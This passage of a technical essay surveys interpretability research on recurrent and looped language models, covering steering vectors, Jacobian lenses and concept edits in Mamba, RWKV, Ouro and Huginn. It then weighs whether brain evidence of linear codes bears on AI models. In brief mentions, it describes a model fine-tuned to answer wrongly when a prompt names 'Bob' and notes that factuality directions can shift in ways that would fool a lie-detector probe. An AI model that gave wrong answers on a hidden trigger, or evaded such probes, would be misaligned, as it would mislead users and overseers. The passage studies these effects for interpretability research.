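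Suppose the name of a city writes (1, 1) into a two-entry state. Each of the next three tokens keeps the first entry, halves the second and writes nothing new, so the state becomes (1, 0.125). If *C* has the weights (0, 1) at that point, only 0.125 reaches the residual stream. Applying the weights (1, 0) directly to the state still gives 1. A probe applied only to the residual stream could therefore miss a concept that the state still holds.

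An edit to the state also has predictable effects inside its own block. If a researcher adds *v* to the state at one token, the next state changes by exactly *A*(*t* + 1)*v*. The coefficients stay the same because they depend on input from lower blocks, which the edit can't affect while the text is fixed. Hewitt denied that adding a vector to the residual stream has such a simple effect in general. His objection still applies to Mamba's higher blocks, which respond nonlinearly to what the edited block adds to the stream.

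### Steering and probing Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried transformer techniques on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. To steer the models, they used pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, where one answer showed a behaviour such as survival instinct and the other did not. They computed the steering vector as the average difference between the activation vectors for the two answers.

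They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Each maximum comes from the layer that responded most, so typical effects were smaller. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistently.

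Linear probes also transferred between contexts that led to opposite behaviour. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". Probes trained only on the Alice prompts could still pick out the correct answers on the Bob prompts, where the model's output was wrong.

They also computed steering vectors for the recurrent state. To control what RWKV wrote, they added a vector only once, at the last token before the response, and the state carried it forward. A vector for French instead of English made the model tell a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than their separate effects would suggest. According to the researchers, this is because steering the stream already changes the state.

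Mamba and RWKV have pre-norm residual blocks, like modern transformers, and all of these models learned to predict the next token. Either feature could explain why the techniques transferred, so these results don't show why the models have linear codes.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent steering study, but it is even less relevant to the question. Its method raised benchmark performance by an average of 8.27% across several state-space models, but it works by multiplying activity by a constant. In a small Mamba model, it multiplied activity in 668 of 768 subspaces by two or five. Scaling so many subspaces at once can't show whether adding the direction for one concept has the intended effect.

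### The Jacobian lens on recurrent states

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) looked for individual concepts in Mamba's state. It used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers earlier that year. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector would change if an entry of another changed slightly. Here it shows how changing an activation vector inside the model would change the final vector, from which the model computes its word scores. Wang and Reid averaged this table over 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

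Suppose the average Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and the activation vector is (3, 1). Their product, (2, 3), estimates what this activity contributes to the final vector. If the output matrix uses the first entry as the score for "Boston" and the second as the score for "Seattle", Seattle ranks first, by 3 to 2. The logit lens skips the Jacobian, so it would rank Boston first, by 3 to 1.

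The Jacobian lens reads "Seattle" by applying the weights (1, 0) to the activation vector. This is a linear readout, although nobody fitted it to examples labelled "Seattle". The lens uses one average Jacobian per block, so if it reads a concept reliably, much the same weights must work across all texts and token positions.

The test used six families of prompts: multi-step questions, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association and correcting typos. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept. For example, "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" requires the model to get from Seattle to Canada. The lens ranks every word in the vocabulary, and the score depends on the best rank that the intermediate concept reaches in any block. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside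 the top 100 scores 0. Mamba-2 had these average scores:

| Task family | Residual stream | State | Both combined | State with entries shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
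| Typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state did better than the residual stream in all six families. Shuffling its entries before applying the lens removed most of the signal, so the result isn't just due to the state having many entries. Combining the two usually helped further, which suggests they hold partly different information.

The large gap for order of operations overstates the state's advantage, because the tuned lens reads that information from Mamba-2's residual stream better than the Jacobian lens does. The tuned lens, which learns a linear map for each layer to predict the final output, scored 0.666 on the stream. The state still scored higher, at 0.795, and it also beat the tuned lens in the other five families.

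In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, the state did better in four or five of the six families. These counts slightly favor the state because Wang and Reid used whichever version of the state lens scored best in each family.

Pythia, a transformer of about the same size as Mamba-2, scored 0.736 on order of operations from its residual stream alone. Wang and Reid caution that comparisons between their models don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in training data, size, tokeniser and competence. Pythia's score therefore doesn't show that Mamba stores in its state what a transformer keeps in its stream. Comparing the state and the stream within one model avoids this problem but can't show what a model without a residual stream would do.

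### Holding a concept and using it

On the Space Needle prompt, the state lens in block 28 of Mamba-2 ranked Seattle first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, however, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in every block over the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The state lens uses the same weights at every token, so this recurrent system had a readout for Seattle that stayed fixed over time.

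Other concepts behaved differently. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, May became readable in the residual stream towards the end but never entered the state lens's top 100, though the model still answered correctly.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five predictions in at least one block. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered 7.5 words on average in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 from Pythia's residual stream. But the count was only 0.3 when a subset of Mamba-1's blocks was used. Because it depends so heavily on how many blocks are read, it is a poor measure of how much a model remembers.

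To test whether these directions also control behaviour, the researchers replaced one concept with another. Coordinate exchange, the published method, swaps the amounts of the two concepts. Suppose that Canada lies along (1, 0), Brazil lies along (0, 1) and the activity is (−2, 0). Swapping gives (0, −2), which is further from Brazil than before. Wang and Reid's alternative always moves towards the target, by an amount that depends on the size of the Canada reading but not its sign:

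new *x* = *x* + |*x* · *a*| (*b* − *a*)

With *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), the activity becomes (−4, 2), which does contain more of Brazil.

The model completed prompts such as "Name a country", and an edit succeeded if the target word entered its top five predictions. Editing both the state and the stream in Mamba-2 succeeded in 114 of 335 trials with coordinate exchange and 333 with the new method. The two methods make edits of different sizes, so these counts aren't a fair comparison. Editing the state alone succeeded in 258 trials, while edits of matching size in random directions never succeeded, which shows that the direction matters.

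Getting a model to use the new concept in further reasoning was much harder. If Newton replaces Einstein in a question about a scientist's first name, the answer should become "Isaac", but the edited models often output "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and the stream together produced it in none. In Mamba-2, editing the state worked in only 2 of 90 trials, and the unedited model gave the target answer in one of the 90.

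A deletion experiment raises further doubt about whether Mamba-2 relies on the directions that the lens reads. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of these directions from the state in every block of the middle half of the network, and all 37 previously correct answers remained correct. The model may have had the same information in its residual stream, or it may read the state along other directions. Either way, the evidence that the recurrent state can be read is much clearer than the evidence that it can be steered.

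### Transformers that reuse their layers

A looped transformer is recurrent through depth instead of through the text, because it runs the same layers several times on each token. This is close to the equivalence that Liao and Poggio described between recurrent circuits and residual networks with shared weights.

Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in an earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests. At each repetition, Huginn also feeds its encoding of the prompt back into the core.

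Repetition can produce very stable directions. The researchers fitted Jacobian lenses to different repetitions of Huginn's core, measuring each one's effect on the state a fixed number of layers later. The matrices for two repetitions had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so a readout fitted in one repetition should work in another. The average similarity in Ouro was lower, at 0.885.

But a concept can also fail to pass linearly from one loop to the next. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", Ouro's first loop contained only words such as "boots" and "footwear", while "Italy" was readable in the second and third loops. When the researchers used an average Jacobian to map the second loop's activity into the third, the resulting Italy signal was about a tenth as strong as the third loop's actual signal, and no stronger than a control. The whole vector kept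 between 27% and 46% of its size.

Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the model to predict the next token at the end of every loop. In their account, each loop converts its results into a form that the output matrix can decode, and the next loop computes the concept again. The evidence for the break comes mainly from one concept. An average Jacobian would also fail to detect a concept that is carried across the boundary in a different way for each prompt.

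Editing experiments support their account, though. Swapping a concept in loops two to four changed the answer as intended in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when the researchers swapped it only in loop two. When the swap in loop two alone failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the end of loop four, while the original answer returned to first. Deleting one concept direction in loop two changed none of 42 correct answers, but deleting ten directions left only six of them correct. Later loops could evidently repair a small deletion but not a large one. The opposing updates that Patrawala and colleagues measured in ordinary transformers may be a milder form of the same behaviour.

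Huginn's apparently more durable memory depends on receiving the prompt's encoding again at each repetition. For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo became readable by the second or third repetition and stayed readable through all 16. When the researchers cut off the encoding from the eighth repetition onwards, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and soon after to chance. When they substituted another prompt's encoding, even as late as the twelfth repetition, the model switched to that prompt's answer in all 30 configurations.

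Huginn therefore recomputes the answer at each repetition, whereas a line attractor in a model of cortex can hold a value after its input ends. Both looped models have skip connections within their layers, but they differ in training and in how they receive the prompt, so the comparison can't show which feature causes the difference.

### Do ordinary transformers keep their directions fixed?

The separate-causes argument contrasts cortex, where codes may shift, with language models, whose directions supposedly stay fixed. A direction in a transformer could change between layers, tokens, or contexts, or over further training. The shifting codes in cortex change during a trial, so the closest counterpart in a transformer is change from token to token.

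Change across layers has received the most attention. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each of its 32 layers, at the last token of about 1,000 text samples. The activity of most units was strongly correlated from one measurement to the next. The researchers also plotted each unit's activity against its rate of change across layers. The paths made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled.

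These rotations don't show that any concept changes direction. Any quantity that rises and falls traces loops when plotted against its rate of change, because the point moves right in the upper half of the plot while the quantity rises and left in the lower half while it falls. A concept could stay along (1, 0) while its strength goes from 1 to 2 to 1 to 0, and the plot would still show part of a loop.

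Fernando and Guitchounts also replaced the stream's activity at various layers with points from a two-dimensional plane. After replacements in the middle layers, the activity tended to return to its usual path, which resembles the way an attractor corrects disturbances. Replacements at the first and last layers sent the activity far away. However, each replacement discards everything outside the plane, so it is a much cruder disturbance than adding a steering vector.

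The lenses provide better evidence about concepts. The logit lens assumes that a word has the same readout direction at every layer, while the Jacobian lens allows a different one at each layer. In Pythia, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts better in all six task families, scoring 0.470 against 0.296 on multi-step questions, for instance. Readout directions in this ordinary transformer therefore change with depth despite the skip connections, though the logit lens did well enough to suggest that they are partly shared across layers. The change can also be orderly, since a single average Jacobian carried the Italy signal across 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, which has no loops.

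There is less evidence about change from token to token. The success of the Jacobian lens suggests that many readouts work at more than one position, but an average over positions can hide a direction that drifts. A proper test would fit a probe at one token and apply it to the same concept at later ones, which is the language-model version of cross-temporal decoding. The code may move by design in Mamba-3, a recurrent model whose state update uses complex numbers and so can rotate the state as well as shrink it. Wang and Reid fitted its lens in coordinates that rotate with the current token.

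Changes of context can have larger effects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic information mostly stayed the same.

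That pattern differs from a rotating code in cortex. If the direction for factuality had turned, readings for generic statements should have changed too. Suppose instead that all true statements start at (1, 0), and that a conversation moves those about its subject to (−1, 0). The weights (1, 0) still give the correct sign for other statements but the wrong sign for those under discussion. The direction may have stayed where it was while the model's treatment of those statements changed. This could be worse than a rotation for anyone hoping to use the direction as a lie detector, because checking it on unrelated facts would not reveal the problem.

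Even within one kind of task, a behaviour may not have a single direction. Braun found that steering Llama 2 was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 0) and the other half by (0, 1), the average difference is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees away from each pair's difference. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. In the same thesis, Braun compared seven ways of wording the prompts used to compute the steering vectors. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A change in a fitted direction is therefore weak evidence that the old direction has stopped working.

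The same caution applies to changes caused by training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compares a small Qwen model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each model, a single direction separated 200 mathematics prompts from 200 factual questions almost perfectly, but the two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. They matched well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network.

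The old direction would still capture 45% of the average separation between the two groups in the trained model, which might be enough to sort them. Several directions fit these prompts almost equally well. Even in the original model, two methods of finding the direction gave results about 32 degrees apart on average. Word frequencies alone also separated the groups almost perfectly, so the direction may have tracked vocabulary more than reasoning.

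Wang and Reid's work on Ouro suggests that refitting the lenses can be enough after further training. They fitted new lenses to a version of the model trained further on about 8.3 million reasoning examples, then repeated their tests. Most results were within a few percentage points of the originals.

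## Whether brain evidence bears on language models

According to the separate-causes argument, linear codes have different causes in brains and transformers, so one system is not evidence about the other. The residual stream is a weak candidate for the cause in transformers, since linear codes can appear without it and fail to appear with it. But someone could propose a better candidate, so whether the conclusion follows from different causes still needs to be examined.

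### When one fact makes another redundant

Suppose you are away from home and hear that the house next door has gone dark. This is evidence that your own lights are out, because a power cut would affect both houses. If you already know that there is a power cut, the news about your neighbour adds nothing. Philosophers say that the power cut screens off one house from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* gives the formal condition. A common cause *C* makes events *A* and *B* each more likely, but once we know whether *C* is present, the two events are independent:

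P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)

The vertical bar means "given", and the same equation has to hold when *C* is absent.

Two kinds of knowledge could screen off the evidence from cortex, making it redundant. That evidence bears on language models only through a shared cause, so it would add nothing if researchers already knew that the cause was present. It would also add nothing if they knew that some feature of transformers always produced linear codes, because the probability that transformers have such codes would already be 1.

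The separate-causes argument rules out brain evidence only if the residual stream guarantees linear codes, and it doesn't. If the residual stream only makes them likely, evidence from cortex could still have some bearing on language models.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that a shared cause exists with probability 0.5, and that it affects the chance of linear codes in three systems:

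| | Cortex | Transformer | New architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cause present | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shared cause absent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The transformer is likely to have linear codes either way, perhaps because of its own design. Before we look at any brain, the probability that it has them is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the new architecture.

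Now we learn that cortex has linear codes. The prior probability of this was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and 0.45 of that is from the shared-cause case. The probability of a shared cause therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. This raises the transformer's probability of having linear codes from 0.85 to about 0.87, and the new architecture's from 0.60 to about 0.72.

The increase is how much cortex raises the probability of a shared cause (0.19 here) multiplied by how much that cause matters to the system in question (0.1 for the transformer and 0.6 for the new architecture). With these numbers, the separate-causes argument is nearly right about transformers, but we can learn a good deal from the same recordings about a system whose own design doesn't favour linear codes.

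Probing a model directly gives much stronger evidence than cortex does. Suppose a probe gives a positive result for 95% of concepts that have a linear code and 5% of those that don't. A positive result then raises the probability of a linear code in the new architecture from 0.60 to about 0.97. If the evidence from cortex has already raised that probability to 0.72, the same result raises it to about 0.98. The brain evidence now adds about one percentage point instead of twelve. But the probe tests only one concept, so evidence from cortex can still be useful for concepts nobody has probed and models nobody has built.

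Brain evidence can also raise the new architecture's probability only to 0.9, even if it makes us certain of the shared cause. Physicists face a similar limit with Hawking radiation, which black holes should emit but which is too faint to observe, so they study laboratory analogues such as surface waves in water. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses probability theory to argue that these experiments can support the claim that black holes emit this radiation. It also finds that the support levels off, so even a very large and varied set of analogues would not be conclusive.

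*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) replies that such experiments can confirm only the claim about the laboratory system. It points out that the calculation starts by assuming a network of inferences that connects the two systems. The worked example has the same weakness, because it assumes the 0.5 for a shared cause. For neural networks, however, researchers can test the assumption by training networks with and without a proposed cause, as Johnston and Fusi did for learning many tasks, whereas nobody can run that experiment on a black hole.

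### Reasons to expect convergence

Beren did not say why the success of linear methods in neuroscience should bear on artificial networks. Other researchers have offered reasons.

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that language models and the human language system may have converged on a similar strategy. Both represent language as patterns of activity across many units, and both learn from the statistics of words in context. Their main evidence comes from encoding models, which predict the activity at each recording site in the brain as a weighted sum of a language model's activity. In one study of a language area in the frontal lobe, such a model predicted the response to words left out of the fitting. In another study, of about 100 hours of natural conversation, activity from a speech-recognition model predicted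 brain activity far better than labels for phonemes or parts of speech did.

An encoding model can connect particular linear codes in the brain and a language model. Suppose the activity at one recording site equals the activity of the language model's first unit plus twice that of its second, and that this site indicates whether a noun is plural. Then the same weighted sum indicates whether the noun is plural in the language model. In general, any variable that can be read linearly from the predicted part of the brain's activity can also be read linearly from the language model.

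A good fit doesn't show that any particular concept has a linear code. Two networks with identical activity predict each other perfectly, even if both hold a variable in the "exactly one" pattern that no linear readout can recover. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) similarly argues that successful encoding shows that information relevant to the brain is linearly accessible in the model, but not which components of the model carry it. Nastase and colleagues also accept that encoding results alone don't show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm.

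Cao and Yamins offer a more general reason, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so any two systems that solve it are more likely to resemble each other. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi turn this idea into theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units also match, apart from scaling.

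Under their basic theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every unit whose nonlinear step matters for the task must have a matching unit in the other network. For example, if solving the task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units have a match.

A small example shows why. Suppose the inputs to two units are *a* and *b* in one network, and *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* in the other. A linear map converts between these inputs. Each unit then replaces negative values with zero:

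| *a*, *b* | Network 1 | Network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 1, −1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| −1, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| −1, −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

No linear map now converts the first network's activity into the second's, even with a constant added. To fit the last two rows, the map would have to ignore the first network's second unit. But the first two rows differ only in that unit, and the map must give different results for them. Networks can therefore stay linearly related across a nonlinear step only if their units match.

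Another theorem shows that if two networks without redundant units agree at the final layer, they also agree at every earlier layer, except in rare special cases. This helps explain a finding in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) about image networks trained from different random starting points. The networks' activity was nearly linearly related before each nonlinear step, only moderately so after it, and nearly linearly related again before the next.

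If these theorems applied to both cortex and language models, brain evidence would be very strong, because a variable with a linear code in one system would have a linear code in the other. But nonlinear codes would also be shared, so the theorems don't predict that the shared codes are linear.

The theory probably doesn't apply in full, either. It concerns solutions to the same task, and cortex does much more than predict words. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less alignment between systems that learn different tasks about the same world. They also leave open whether brains lack redundant units, and they think the theory likely extends to recurrent networks but haven't fully proved it. Skip connections are not an obstacle in the theory, though. Two transformers' residual streams can align up to a linear map, even though the stream's individual coordinates have no special status.

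*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks. Harder versions of the tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. This supports convergence among recurrent networks, but the study did not compare them with transformers. The GRUs that repeated sequences are a reason not to expect too much convergence, since small and large networks solved the same task with different kinds of code.

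Another kind of experiment tests whether language models need their resemblance to the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. These models did worse on other tests of language, and the study concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler interpretation is that brain activity during language use reflects grammar and meaning, so training a model to predict it poorly may just remove information about them. Brains and language models would then need the same information, but they could still encode it differently.

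### Shared predictions without a shared mechanism

Critics of these comparisons argue that a model can predict brain activity without computing as the brain does. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared language models with brain scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. The match was consistent across languages, layers and model architectures, but neither the predictability of words nor the number of dimensions in a model's activity explained which layers matched best. The study concludes that the match reflects stable structure that persists through the models' transformations, and that it is weaker evidence of shared computation than researchers had assumed.

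*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applied stricter controls, and none of its comparisons passed every test for structural alignment. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains what is missing by distinguishing models that only describe or predict a phenomenon from those that also identify the parts and activities that produce it.

These are good objections to claims of a shared mechanism, but the inference from cortex to language models doesn't require one. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, although sharks are fish and dolphins descend from land mammals. A shark's tail moves from side to side and a dolphin's up and down, but water slows both animals, so a dolphin's shape is still evidence about the shape of a fast-swimming animal that nobody has seen. The same could be true of linear codes if reading a variable with a weighted sum helps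 any system that must use it quickly.

The main disagreement about why brains and models match is over which cause they share. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes two explanations from earlier work. One is that both systems learn by correcting their predictions, and the other is that both acquire very general representations from similar natural input. Either would make evidence from cortex relevant, but to different models. A model trained on the same text with another objective might lose the resemblance if prediction is responsible, but should keep it if the input is.

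A more serious difficulty is that networks that compute the same function need not have similar codes at all. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, which multiply their input by one set of weights and then by another. (Lukas Braun is not the author of the steering thesis.) If the middle layer has only one unit, a network with weights 2 and 3 computes the same function as one with weights 1 and 6, but its middle unit is twice as active. Larger networks can compute the same function in far more ways, and in many of them the internal activity does not reflect the task. Conversely, a linear map can predict one network's activity very well from another's even though the two compute different functions.

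Requiring a network to tolerate errors in its weights removes much of this freedom. If every weight is too large by 0.1, the network with weights 1 and 6 multiplies its input by 6.71 instead of 6, while the one with weights 2 and 3 multiplies it by 6.51. In the full analysis, networks that tolerate such errors must have internal codes that reflect the task, whereas networks that tolerate noisy inputs need not. Braun and colleagues suggest that the advantage of tolerating weight errors may explain why artificial and biological networks often resemble each other. Brains plausibly benefit from this tolerance, because the connections between neurons fluctuate. But the exact results concern networks that are linear throughout, so they can't show that this tolerance favours linear codes over nonlinear ones.

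### Linear tools find linear codes

Beren also worried that his own evidence was biased, because people may be good at recognising only linear features and so would keep finding them in neural networks and miss everything else. AI researchers and neuroscientists both rely on linear regression, linear classifiers and principal component analysis, so their findings could look alike because both groups miss nonlinear features.

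Suppose, in the worked example, that these methods make cortex appear linear with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4 even without a shared cause. Finding linear codes in cortex then raises the probability of a shared cause only from 0.5 to 0.53, and the new architecture's probability from 0.60 to 0.62, so most of the earlier gain disappears.

However, linear probes failed on the small GRUs, so linear methods can reveal a nonlinear code by failing. To know how selective the evidence from cortex is, we would need to know how often decoders fail there, and researchers may not publish many of those failures.

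A subtler bias affects variables that are linearly readable. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to report two independent yes-or-no features of their input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The networks learned both perfectly and read both from their last hidden layer with a linear classifier. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

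An analysis that keeps the directions with the most variance would therefore show the easy feature clearly and largely miss the hard one. Comparing networks with a standard measure of similarity was also misleading, because a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features earlier. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part is that a nonlinear feature can have several incompatible codes. For the "exactly one" variable, with inputs *a* and *b*, one network might use units that compute max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*), and another might use max(0, *a* + *b*) and max(0, *a* + *b* − 1):

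| *a*, *b* | Network 1 | Network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The weights (1, 1) read the variable from the first network, and (1, −2) read it from the second. The first network has the same activity for "neither" and "both", and the second has the same activity for the two "exactly one" cases. Both networks therefore have a linear code for the variable, but neither network's activity is enough to predict the other's. A comparison between a brain and a language model could therefore overstate their similarity because easy features dominate, and understate what they share for harder features.

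Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for the observed similarities. The features that are easiest to compute may dominate in every system, which would help explain why quite different architectures match brain activity about equally well. Alternatively, real constraints may push learning systems towards similar codes. If the first explanation is right, linear codes for simple variables in cortex tell us little about concepts such as honesty, which may be among the harder ones for a language model to compute.

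Intervening on activity can show that a feature matters, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because researchers usually use the same linear tools to choose what to edit.

Lampinen and colleagues also give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a code that those tools would miss. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, so a system can compute correctly without any simple readout of its variables. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which they take as a hint that practical constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats. A limit on time or energy would be a reason for cortex and language models to share such formats, though simple formats need not be linear.

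### What recordings from cortex can still add

Brain recordings can suggest what to look for in language models even when they barely change the probability of linear codes. Nastase and colleagues discuss brain signals about a word that appear before the person hears it. A linear map fitted to these early signals does not transfer directly to activity after the word begins. The code may change direction when the word arrives, or the brain may hold a range of likely features beforehand and settle on one word only later. Nastase and colleagues favour the second interpretation.

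Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by fitting a probe for a word just before it appears and applying it at the word itself. The probe might well fail in a transformer, because the final layer at the earlier position has to produce scores for the next word, whereas processing at the next position starts from the word's embedding. If it did, a steering vector for an expected concept might not work once the concept has appeared in the text.

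The rotated memories in mouse auditory cortex suggest another test. If a language model also protects earlier information by rotating it, a probe fitted early in a passage should fail mainly after similar material arrives. A transformer needs this protection less, because attention can return to earlier positions in the text. A recurrent model such as Mamba has to keep old and new information in one state, so the hypothesis is more plausible for Mamba than for a transformer such as GPT-2.

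Evidence from cortex is also most informative about recurrent architectures without skip connections, since their design gives less reason to expect linear codes. But artificial networks, such as the plain recurrent networks that learned belief states, have already supplied some of the same evidence, and each new result like theirs reduces how much cortex can add. Suppose we use the worked example's probabilities for the new architecture and first learn that one such network has linear codes. This raises the probability for the next network of that kind from 0.60 to 0.75. Learning about cortex then raises it to 0.82, a gain of 7 points instead of the 12 that cortex would add on its own.

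Animal experiments also include tasks that tests of artificial networks often leave out, such as holding one item in memory for several seconds while other neural activity changes. The task is similar for a recurrent language model that may need a fact at any later token. Since Murray and colleagues found a fixed subspace in monkeys, it is sensible to start by fitting one readout across many of the model's tokens, and to refit it at each token only if that fails.
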